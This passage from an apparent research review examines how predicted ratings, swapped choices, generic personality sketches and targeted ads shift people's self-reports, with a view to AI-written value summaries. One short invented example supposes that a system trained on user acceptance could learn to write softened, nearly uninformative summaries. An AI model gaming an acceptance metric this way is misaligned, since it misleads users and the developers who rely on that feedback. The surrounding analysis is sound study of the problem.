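Among people who saw the prediction before the episode and were not told the system was tentative, those shown a high prediction (4.5 stars) gave ratings 0.70 stars higher than those shown a low one (1.5 stars). That is a shift of 0.23 stars for each star of difference between the predictions. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22 stars. The low prediction appears to have had the larger effect, lowering ratings by 0.44 stars from that average, while the high prediction raised them by 0.26. Part of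 this gap arises because the low prediction was further from 3.22 than the high one.

Telling everyone 4.5 or 1.5 is crude, so the researchers next built a working recommender from the ratings they had collected. Each of 197 new participants rated shows they knew, and the software then picked one they had not seen and predicted their rating of it. Some people saw that prediction unaltered, some saw it 1.5 stars too high or too low, and some saw nothing. Because people watched different shows, the researchers measured how far each rating ended up from the software's real prediction:

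rating drift = actual rating − unaltered prediction

The mean drift was +0.40 stars for people who saw raised predictions and −0.12 for those who saw lowered ones. The difference of 0.52 stars is a pull of 0.17 stars per star, somewhat weaker than with the fixed numbers. This time the two displays moved people equally, by 0.26 stars in each direction from the group that saw no prediction. The software recommended only shows with predictions between 2.5 and 3.5, so few viewers probably loved or hated what they watched. People with stronger reactions might have moved less.

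Mean drift was almost the same for people who saw an accurate prediction (0.13) as for people who saw none (0.14). Seeing an accurate prediction could still have moved each person's rating toward it without changing the average, much as the effects of true and false summaries can cancel out across a group. Ratings should then have clustered more tightly around the predictions, but they did not (the standard deviations were 0.96 and 0.94). However, about 50 people per group is too few to detect a modest tightening.

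In the last of the three experiments, each participant rated a series of jokes shown with predicted ratings that had been shifted by varying amounts. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect grew linearly with the size of the shift, so even a small error in a prediction should still have a small effect.

### Evidence about quality or a starting number

Someone who sees a predicted rating of 4.5 stars may treat it as evidence that the show is good, or that people with her tastes enjoy it. Or she may start from 4.5 and adjust too little. The distinction matters for value summaries because a person who treats a summary as evidence should discount it if she has reason to distrust it, whereas a starting number should influence her answer regardless of its source.

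The comedy experiment described the recommender as unreliable to some participants, who read that it was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25, or 0.08 per star, which could be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring in recommender systems is "not a purely numerical or priming-based effect".

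The conclusion is stronger than the data support. A large gap between one pair of groups and an unreliable gap between another do not show that the gaps differ. The observed gaps differ by 0.45 stars, and the means and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that difference. A warning may well weaken the pull of a predicted rating, but chance could have produced the whole improvement in this experiment.

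The timing of the display made no detectable difference. The gap was 0.70 stars when people saw the prediction before the episode and 0.55 when they saw it afterwards, so the prediction can change the rating without affecting how people experience the episode. This weakens the idea that people use the prediction as evidence about quality, since someone who has just watched a comedy already knows whether she found it funny. But she may be unsure whether mild amusement deserves 3 stars or 3.5, and take the prediction as a hint about how to use the scale.

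The straight line in the joke experiment fits both explanations. People could produce it by adjusting too little from a starting number or by averaging their own impression with the prediction, giving the prediction a constant weight. Absurd predictions would be a better test, because someone weighing evidence should ignore them. The wine experiment comes closest to this, because its students knew where their numbers came from. Ariely and colleagues argue that its result cannot be a rational response to information.

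People can sensibly treat a predicted rating as evidence about a film they have not seen. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues report a field experiment that asked MovieLens members what they expected of unwatched films, to separate the effect of the information in a recommendation from the effect of seeing the title. The recommendations changed members' expectations and, through them, what members watched. Once people have seen a film, it is more plausible that the prediction serves as a starting number for their own rating, though the comedy experiment is consistent with both explanations.

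Whichever explanation is right, the shift in ratings in the displacement experiments is a suggestion effect as defined earlier. The displayed ratings were randomly set too high or too low, so the shift depended on what the screen showed rather than on what was true of the viewer.

### Asking before showing

*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that recommendations can influence spending as well as ratings. The group also studied the effect on spending directly in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*. Willingness to pay is a useful second measure because a predicted rating might change people's ratings only by suggesting how to use the star scale, which would give them no reason to offer more money.

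In the 2019 paper, the group investigated whether displaying the rating differently could reduce the bias. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, found that users of a music app became pickier after it made them wait a few seconds before rating a song, although that change didn't involve predictions. The most direct way to prevent bias from a predicted rating is to hide it until the person has given their own. This fully protects their first rating from the prediction, but it is worth doing only if that rating adds information the system doesn't already have.

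*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides good evidence that people can predict whether they will like a film. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8 per cent of the prompts but still made forecasts for 26,020 member-film pairs. In 551 of these pairs, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

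Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation for the site's own predictions was 0.34. The researchers also trained stronger recommenders on up to 33 million ratings, and these reached between 0.54 and 0.59. Adding the member's forecast to the information available to the recommenders cut the average squared error by 26 per cent. However, the trained recommenders ranked a single member's films about as well as the member did.

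MovieLens displays its predictions next to films, so some members probably saw one when they entered their later rating. If seeing a prediction pulled their ratings toward it, the site's predictions would have looked more accurate than they were, yet they were still far less accurate in the comparison.

A forecast might also cause the rating that seems to confirm it. A member who predicted 4 stars in March could remember this in May and give the film 4 stars to be consistent. The same concern applies to people who affirm an inference and then make matching choices. Chen and colleagues found 238 forecasts for films that members said they had not seen but had in fact rated at least thirty days earlier, usually about four years earlier. These forecasts could not have influenced the existing ratings, yet the two had a correlation of 0.67.

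This shows that forecasts carry information about taste even without the effect of consistency. But the two sets of films were too different to conclude that consistency added only the 0.02 between 0.67 and 0.69. The films that members had already rated were older and much more widely rated, and the members who rated them were heavier users of the site. On these films the recommenders matched or beat the members, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.73. Some members may also have half remembered a film they had seen years before, which would improve the forecast without affecting the old rating.

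Chen and colleagues also checked whether members had copied predictions seen elsewhere on the site. Members' forecasts matched the site's prediction to the nearest half star 14.9 per cent of the time. Randomly pairing each member's forecasts with predictions for other films they had been asked about gave a match rate of 13.1 per cent, so direct copying can explain very little.

The study covers only the small share of predictions that led to a rating, on a site for film enthusiasts. Within those limits, it gives a reason to ask for people's ratings before showing them predictions. People who see a prediction first may partly repeat it in their rating, and the system loses a chance to collect information it could not work out from past ratings.

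### Removing the influence by calculation

Asking for ratings before showing predictions can't correct the millions of ratings that people have already given next to predictions. If an experiment has measured how much predictions influence ratings, an analyst could try to subtract that influence. Suppose a rating is a weighted average of the viewer's own opinion and the prediction, with a weight of 0.2 on the prediction. A viewer who saw 4.5 and gave 3.5 would then have had an opinion of (3.5 − 0.2 × 4.5) ÷ 0.8, or 3.25. But 0.2 is an average across people, so the correction would introduce an error into the rating of someone who ignored the prediction and meant 3.5.

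Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempted something more ambitious. They tried to recover people's own ratings from a single table of users and items, with no experiment and no record of what anyone had seen. They start from this equation:

R_obs = R_true + R_recom

R_obs is the table of observed ratings, R_true contains the ratings that reflect people's own preferences, and R_recom is the recommender's contribution. Any observed rating could belong to R_true or R_recom, so the equation alone has infinitely many solutions.

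The researchers narrow these down with five assumptions. The recommender predicts a user's ratings from her ratings of similar items. Users accept its suggestions with some overall probability, which replaces the unknown record of who accepted what. Recommendations leave each user's average rating, and the overall magnitude of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged. The effect of each further round of feedback shrinks in powers of a constant α between 0 and 1. The combined effect of all rounds is limited, so the recommender never outweighs people's real tastes.

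A standard technique called singular value decomposition then breaks the table into patterns of shared taste, such as a tendency for people who like one war film to like others. Each pattern has a strength, σ. Under the five assumptions, feedback leaves the patterns themselves alone and makes them stronger:

σ_obs = σ_true ÷ (1 − α × σ_true²)

Solving this for the original strength gives the correction:

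σ_true = −1 ÷ (2α × σ_obs) + √(1 ÷ (4α² × σ_obs²) + 1 ÷ α)

When α is 1, the value the researchers used for real data, an observed strength of 0.5 becomes 0.41 and an observed strength of 2 becomes 0.78. The calculation weakens the strongest patterns most, since feedback would have inflated them.

They then estimated what share of the ratings in each collection a recommender had affected. The estimates were 4 and 5 per cent for two collections of joke ratings gathered without a recommender, 27 per cent for Netflix, and 28 to 38 per cent for three MovieLens collections. They also used data from MusicLab, an online music experiment in which some people could see how often others had downloaded each song. The estimate was 15 per cent for people who saw the download counts and 11 per cent for those who didn't.

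These results run in the expected direction, but they are better evidence about whole collections of ratings than about any one rating. People may like the same war films because they share a taste, but the calculation weakens that pattern as if a recommender had helped create it. It also assumes that users' average ratings have not changed, so it could not detect a display that made everyone rate more generously. It models which suggestions people accept, not how far a displayed number moves a rating. Sinha and colleagues call R_true "a convenient fiction" and include in it the influence of advertisements and friends. They concede that nobody can know which recommendations a user followed and agreed with without interviewing the user. Random displacement avoids much of this guesswork because the experimenter knows what each person saw.

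### A star rating and a statement about values

Like a value summary, a displayed rating is a system's estimate of something personal, shown to people just before they report on it. The pre-selected levels in the MIT interface are the closest match to a displayed rating. The shift of around 0.2 stars in people's ratings for each one-star change in the displayed rating has no direct equivalent when people can only affirm or remove a sentence.

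A predicted rating and a summary of someone's values also differ in what the person can learn from them. Chen and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the film's general appeal, the member's generosity with stars, how well the film suits that member, and the mood of the occasion. A predicted rating can tell a viewer about the film's general appeal, which many other people have already judged. A statement such as "You value tradition" can only be evidence about the person it describes. It draws on conduct that she has usually witnessed herself, so she has less reason to defer to it unless it reveals something she had overlooked.

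A viewer rates one episode that she has just watched, whereas a judgment about tradition has to cover years of choices that point in different directions, so a suggestion could have more influence on it. But people's views on tradition may also be firmer, since many have argued about it with their families for decades, while few have a stake in how many stars they give a comedy. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, their two ratings had a correlation of 0.86. A comparable figure for people's ratings of their own values, with no summary shown in between, would show how stable those ratings are to begin with.

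## Choice blindness: people told they chose what they did not choose

A predicted rating tells people what they will probably like, whereas researchers in choice blindness experiments mislead people about what they have already chosen. A participant picks one of two options or answers a survey question. The experimenter secretly switches the choice or answer, presents it as the participant's own and asks her to explain it. Choice blindness is her failure to notice the switch. A value summary also tells people something about their own choices, so these experiments help show how much we can infer when someone reads a statement about herself and doesn't object.

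### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

The original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), used a card trick. The experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid one across the table. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter slid over the hidden card, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected and explained why they preferred it.

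The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it, leaving 354 swaps to analyse. People objected immediately to 46 (13 per cent). Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly specific questions and let anyone with suspicions sort through the pictures. Even on the most generous count, people detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

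People explained their choice of the swapped faces with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did for faces they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had originally picked. One praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph, so a person can miss a swap and still remember some of their real reasons. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a trick if anyone had tried it on them.

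Because few people have much at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the procedure on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

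Participants filled in a survey on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When they turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered versions of those statements. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", so the participant's unchanged rating now expressed the opposite view. The experimenter then asked about two of the altered statements. The participant read each one aloud, the experimenter summed up the position the rating now implied, and the participant explained that position.

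People corrected 41 per cent of the reversals at once and about 47 per cent in total, including those they reported afterwards. They usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. Counting only the explanations on which all three agreed, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

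### What people preferred afterwards

A missed swap would matter less if people went straight back to their original preference. Whether they do is hard to test with ordinary choices, because a choice may change what a person likes but also reveals what they already liked. In older experiments, people rated some pictures, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated the chosen one higher than before. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen found the same pattern when people chose only after rating the pictures twice, so the choice could not have affected either rating. Someone who slightly prefers one picture may happen to rate both about equally at first, but her second rating and her choice will both tend to show the preference.

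A secret swap avoids the problem because what people believe they chose is determined at random. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, who then chose between the same pairs again with no trickery. They picked the face they had originally chosen 93.3 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6 per cent of the time after a swap.

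For undetected swaps, the figure was 43.8 per cent. That may exaggerate the effect of the swap, because people who barely prefer one face are probably more likely both to miss the swap and to change their minds anyway. The drop from 93.3 to 56.6 per cent is more trustworthy because it includes all swaps, detected or not.

People also spent longer looking at the swapped face, which might explain the change in preference because familiarity can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, 20 people held a photo of the face they had rejected for ten seconds, without anyone pretending they had chosen it. They later stuck to their original choice 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent after a swap in another group of 20. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot explain the change.

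However, exposure could explain part of the effect. People in the exposure group stuck to their choice 10 percentage points less often after holding the rejected face than after holding the chosen one. In the swap group, the drop was about 22 points. With so few people, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked participants at Lund University in Sweden to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as a proposal to put the state back in charge of elementary schools. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. A random half of the participants only read out and confirmed each answer shown, and the other half also explained it. Anyone could change an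 answer. Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

The researchers ran the experiment with 140 people and repeated it with 232. Shifts in the table are points on a 100-point scale.

| Result | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that people accepted | 52% | 50% |
| Extra shift toward the false answer after a few minutes | 12.8 | 12.1 |
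| Extra shift toward the false answer after a week | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Accepted false answers: new rating on the opposite side after a week | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers: new rating on the opposite side after a week | 12% | 17% |

The tablet falsified answers at random. The extra shifts come from comparing all the falsified answers, including those people corrected, with the answers it left alone. The effect was weaker but still present after a week, although nobody had mentioned the false answer again.

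When people accepted a false answer as their own, their views had shifted a week later by about 10 points if they had only confirmed the position and about 20 if they had explained it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons for a position strengthens the change. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the false ones (53 per cent against 44 in the first experiment, and 56 against 46 in the repeat). The false answers they still accepted may therefore have come more often from people with weak views, which would be easier to change.

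Counting every false answer avoids this problem. On that measure, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift a few minutes later, a difference that chance could explain in both experiments. People who talked for longer in support of a false answer also did not change more. Giving reasons may well strengthen the effect of false feedback, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

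The change may last longer for some kinds of preference than for others. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also misled people about their choices between faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, those preferences changed at first, but the effect was gone a week later.

Both Lund teams explain the change by self-perception, the idea that people work out what they like partly by observing their own behaviour, much as they would someone else's. On this view, a person who sees that she agreed with a policy takes it as evidence that she supports it. She also partly remembers her real answer, so her next rating is a compromise. This fits the political experiments, where people who accepted a false answer moved about half as far as the tablet had moved their mark. It also means that people's preferences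 can change because they believe they made a choice, even if they never made it.

### Annotators who compared AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the procedure to the comparisons of chatbot responses that developers use to train models on human preferences. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two AI responses in each. On ten of these trials, the next page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the ten, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

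Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. An objection counted only if the participant wrote in the justification that they had not selected the response; criticizing the response was not enough.

Wu then examined which response each justification described. Language-model raters read the justification, the conversation and both responses, without being told whether the participant had detected the swap. They looked for content that matched only one response. For example, praise for "a clear list of steps" matched only the swapped response if the other contained no list. Wu checked the classifications by hand, and a second round of model raters reviewed the justifications that seemed to match the swapped response.

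| What the justification matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The original choice | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 35.5% |
| An explicit objection | 9% |

Only 42 of the 182 undetected swaps (23 per cent) led to a justification that clearly drew on the swapped text. In another 69, the justification fitted the response the person had actually chosen. Wu takes these as signs of an implicit memory of the original choice. A simpler possibility is that some people wrote from memory and hardly read the page. The 91 per cent figure measures how often people let a false record pass, and they demonstrably adopted it far less often.

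The study is a small preprint by one researcher, and participants read unfamiliar texts in which they had no personal stake. They agreed with the existing preference labels for these pairs only 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close. Wu did not ask people to choose again later, so the experiment cannot show whether the swaps changed anyone's preferences. The preprint relies on the earlier choice blindness studies for the claim that swaps change preferences.

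### Whether people really believe the false record

Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. In Wu's experiment, nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Johansson and colleagues argued in 2013 that people are unaware of the swaps they do not report. They cited a then unpublished eye-tracking study in which people's pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they did not report one. However, Wu cites pupil measurements from 2025 that suggest some people register a swap without reporting it.

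Wu replies that this makes no difference to a system that records only people's answers. But it matters to whether the record influences people, because someone who knew it was false has less reason to let it change her mind. The people who didn't object probably include some who noticed the swap and some who didn't, so their later ratings and choices are more informative than their failure to object.

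People might also stay quiet out of politeness, since objecting means telling a researcher that something has gone wrong. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Participants could also say they had misread, without accusing the experimenter of anything. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment had confirmed that people weren't simply afraid to speak up. Many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned about the trick.

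These replies make it unlikely that politeness explains most of the missed swaps, but people's trust in the record still seems to matter. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants corrected 12 per cent of false answers when a magic trick was used to alter a paper survey, and 41 per cent in a separate experiment on a computer. The paper suggests that people know computers malfunction but can hardly imagine the answers on a paper form changing, so they conclude that those answers must be theirs. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

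The most serious objection is that people may accept a swap because they never cared which option they chose. Confidence protects people to some extent. In the political experiments, people had been more confident in the answers they later corrected than in those they let pass (70 versus 56 out of 100 in the first experiment). But in the moral survey, people missed 31 per cent of reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also found that making a choice more relevant to young people did not change how susceptible they were.

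Hall and colleagues add that if missing a reversal proves that someone has no real attitude, then half the Swedish public has no real attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. An unwelcome conclusion can still be true, but the political experiments provide better evidence against this one. A week later, participants put more than 80 per cent of the answers that researchers had not altered on the same side of the scale. They had fairly stable opinions, even though false feedback could change some of them.

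### How much an affirmed inference proves

When someone affirms an inference, how much more likely it is to be true depends on how often people affirm false ones:

odds that it is true after affirmation = odds before × (share of true inferences affirmed ÷ share of false inferences affirmed)

Suppose that half of a system's inferences are true and that people affirm every true one. In the moral and political surveys, people accepted roughly half of the false answers. If they affirm false inferences at the same rate, an affirmed inference has a 67 per cent chance of being true. Wu's annotators missed 91 per cent of swaps. At that rate, the chance falls to 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before anyone was asked. A failure to object is therefore weak evidence that an inference is true.

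If people seldom reject true inferences, their objection to an AI's summary of their values should be stronger evidence than their agreement. But Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them. These mistaken rejections also changed their later preferences.

The acceptance rates in these experiments may not apply to value summaries, because the researchers told deliberate falsehoods, while a value summary is usually an honest inference and often partly correct. If 80 per cent of a system's inferences are true, and people affirm all of the true ones and, again, half of the false ones, an affirmed inference has an 89 per cent chance of being true. People's agreement therefore adds 9 points to the 80 per cent chance that the inference was true before they were asked.

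The experimenters also lied to people about something they had done minutes before. People have more reason to trust a record of their own answer than a computer's guess about their values, so they may find it easier to reject "You value tradition" than to dispute their own mark on a scale. But people in these experiments could check the record against a fresh memory of a single act, which nobody can do with a summary of their values or a false description of their character.

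Strandberg and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the procedure could be used on personal values. They asked whether people might become more altruistic or patriotic by accepting and defending a false belief about their values. Little was known at the time about how such false feedback would affect later attitudes or behaviour. An experimenter could test this by reversing some of the inferences in people's real summaries and measuring their values again a week later.

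## Personality descriptions and labels that are generic or false

A description of someone's character, unlike a false record of a choice, can be true of her without distinguishing her from anyone else. Psychologists have given people such descriptions since the 1940s, mostly to see whether people would accept them. Fewer experiments have tested whether a description changes how people see themselves or what they do.

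### One description for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) reported a demonstration on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a test about hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody would see a neighbour's copy.

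They rated the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, though they marked some statements true much more often than others.

| What the statement claimed | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to criticize yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes seriously doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
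| You think independently and want proof | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Security is one of your main goals | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

The students may well have been right about themselves. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research that followed and rejected the idea that people who accept such statements must be gullible, because many of the statements do fit. Forer objected that agreement proves nothing about the test that supposedly produced the sketch. 38 of 39 students called themselves self-critical, so that answer doesn't distinguish them from one another. The class was more divided on the statement about unrealistic aspirations.

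Almost everyone approved of the test as well. The most critical student accepted only 5 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Students' ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. Forer concluded that an overall verdict is more misleading than a verdict on each statement. This favours the MIT interface, in which people judge individual inferences, over a single question such as "Does this summary sound like you?"

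Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Sixteen had given the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered doing so. Forer thought the others were protecting their self-esteem. Whatever the reason, asking people later is a poor way to find out whether a summary impressed them.

### What raises acceptance

Dickson and Kelly found that people accept a generic profile more readily if they think someone wrote it for them. In a 1972 experiment by C. R. Snyder and a colleague, people who believed this rated the profile as more accurate than did people who were told it was generally true of everyone. Several later experiments produced the same result, although two showed no significant difference. A value summary nearly always has this advantage because the system presents it as a description of a particular user.

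People also accept flattering profiles more often than unflattering ones, but some researchers in the review pointed out that making a statement more flattering can also change how many people it is true of. In the MIT study, a participant who reads "You downplay Moral Integrity" may remove the inference because it is unpleasant or because it is wrong. Either way, the software raises its estimate of how much she values integrity.

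The authority of the source had little effect on how accurate people thought the profile was. In one experiment, students with no experience of testing gave the profile to friends, who rated its accuracy at 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment where a psychologist gave it. In another experiment, the average rating was the same whether the profile came from a graduate student or a clinical psychologist. Dickson and Kelly conclude that status matters only for unfavourable profiles, which people accept more readily from someone of high status.

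People were not clearly more willing to accept a personality profile when it seemed to come from a computer. They rated printouts about as highly as handwritten results, and a 1984 experiment found no sign that a computer made unfavourable profiles more acceptable. But those computers appeared only to have scored a questionnaire, and people may find a profile more convincing if it comes from a system that has read years of their messages.

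Asking people how individual a description seems can reveal how generic it is. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene that compared students' real results on a personality inventory with a generic profile and with an inverted profile, which reversed their scores. The students rated the generic profile as more accurate than their real results but less individual. People can therefore recognise that a description would fit almost anyone and still call it accurate, which a system that collects only accuracy ratings will miss.

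People can also sometimes reject a specific description that is wrong. In a 1979 study, Greene and colleagues asked students to identify their own profile when it was paired with its opposite. Senior and graduate students did this reliably. Second-year students failed in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but succeeded in the second. They were better at recognising their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personal characteristics.

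### Rewriting an inference until everyone agrees

Forer argued that people differ less in which traits they have than in how strong each trait is relative to the others. Values are similar, since most people care to some degree about both privacy and their family's approval. "You value privacy" therefore does little to distinguish one person from another, because it leaves out what they would give up for privacy. "You put privacy above family approval" is more informative, but more people will reject it.

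In an invented example, a company's AI system has 1,000 users, 300 of whom put privacy above family approval. The system tells all 1,000 that they put privacy above family approval, and 90 per cent of the 300 accept this description, along with 20 per cent of the other 700. The company then softens the wording to "You value your privacy, though your family's opinion matters to you too." Now 96 per cent of the 300 accept it, and so do 95 per cent of the others.

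| Result | Specific wording | Softened wording |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances among the 300 who put privacy first | 270 | 288 |
| Acceptances among the other 700 | 140 | 665 |
| Overall acceptance | 41% | 95% |
| Chance that someone who accepts puts privacy first | 66% | 30% |
| Chance that someone who rejects puts privacy first | 5% | 26% |

Softening the wording more than doubles acceptance, but it makes the answers almost useless for identifying who puts privacy first. With the specific wording, people who put privacy first are 4.5 times as likely to accept as the others (90 per cent versus 20 per cent), so an acceptance raises the chance that someone puts privacy first from 30 to 66 per cent. With the softened wording, they are only 1.01 times as likely to accept (96 per cent versus 95 per cent), and the chance stays at 30 per cent. A rejection also becomes much less informative.

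This can happen even when everyone answers honestly. The softened sentence is true of most people, so those who accept it are probably correct. But a company that judged its summaries by how often users accepted them would choose the softened version, and a system trained on acceptance could learn to write softened summaries.

### Descriptions that change people

Forer asked students to judge a description, but he did not measure whether they saw themselves differently afterwards. A woman who has always thought of herself as self-critical can accept a description that says so without changing how she sees herself.

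In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, Delaney and Woodyard had people read an astrological profile that said they were either high or low in dominance and the desire for change. The participants then answered items from a personality inventory. Those told they were high in these qualities rated themselves significantly higher on them than those told they were low. Dickson and Kelly note that the experiment does not show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

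A false value summary might have a similar effect, since the descriptions concerned lasting traits and supposedly applied to each reader personally. However, the effect may have been brief, because people answered the inventory just after reading the profile. The profile may also have affected how they interpreted the questions without changing their general view of themselves.

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders, about ten years old, not to drop litter and to clean up after others. One group heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy, another heard that they should be, and a control group heard neither. Telling the children they were tidy changed their measured behaviour considerably more than telling them they should be.

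Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure drawn from the study's data, shows that the children who were told they were tidy increased their use of the wastebasket the most. In a second experiment, also shown in the figure, second graders who were repeatedly told they were good at maths improved their scores more than children in the other conditions. The researchers tested both groups again several weeks after the first tests.

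These results suggest that a description can influence behaviour more than an instruction does. But "you are tidy" is also a compliment, and it tells a child what the adult expects. A boy might pick up a wrapper to keep the teacher's good opinion without thinking of himself as tidy. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because a child can't raise a test score just by wanting to please, though wanting to please could make her work harder. The adults also repeated their message many times, whereas someone may read a value summary only once.

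### Advertisements as descriptions of their audience

In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether a label can affect people when nobody states it. They reasoned that people who know an advertiser chose an ad for them because of their browsing may treat the ad as a statement about who they are.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment with 188 students. After ten minutes online, they all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant that offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Some read that their browsing history had prompted the ad, others that their age and gender had, and the rest got no explanation. The browsing group was the most likely to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and the most willing to buy a discount coupon. Students given the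 age-and-gender explanation were no more willing to buy the coupon than those given no explanation.

That experiment measured what students thought the ad implied about them, not how they saw themselves. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes two further experiments that measured self-perception directly. In one, people who believed their browsing had prompted an ad for a luxury watch rated themselves as more sophisticated than people who saw it as an ordinary ad. In the other, people who believed an ad for an environmentally friendly speaker reflected their behaviour rated themselves as "greener" and were more likely to donate to an environmental charity.

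The donation result shows the label affecting more than interest in the product. People might buy the speaker because they trust the advertiser to know what they like, but that would not explain why they also give money to a charity the ad never mentioned.

The effect failed when the label did not fit. In the fourth experiment, an ad presented hot chocolate as a drink for either outdoors or indoors. The outdoor version did not make people with no interest in outdoor activities see themselves as outdoorsy. Oetting also quotes the paper's finding that an ad accurately targeted at people who dislike the outdoors can make them like the outdoors even less. A label may therefore strengthen an existing tendency more easily than it creates a new one.

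The researchers told people that the ads were matched to their behaviour but had not actually matched them, as they acknowledge in a passage quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* The ad therefore only had to seem plausible given what a person remembered doing, although the information in it must be accurate according to Ohio State University's account. An inaccurate inference could seem plausible to someone who can recall a few examples that support it.

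### Why the label has to fit

One possible explanation is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Bem, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, especially when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. The Lund researchers based their account of choice blindness on this theory.

An ad based on people's browsing interprets something they did. A student who sees one after reading a few restaurant reviews may decide that her reading shows a sophisticated palate. An ad based on her age and gender isn't based on anything she did, which would explain why such ads had no effect. Someone who never goes hiking has no relevant behaviour to interpret and probably already has a clear feeling about hiking. *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, suggests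 that people reject a label unconnected to what they have done.

The theory can also explain the children's behavior. Telling a boy "You are tidy" prompts him to remember the times he used the wastebasket, while "You should be tidy" implies that he has been untidy so far. But other explanations also fit, such as that he trusts adults' opinions of him or wants to live up to a compliment.

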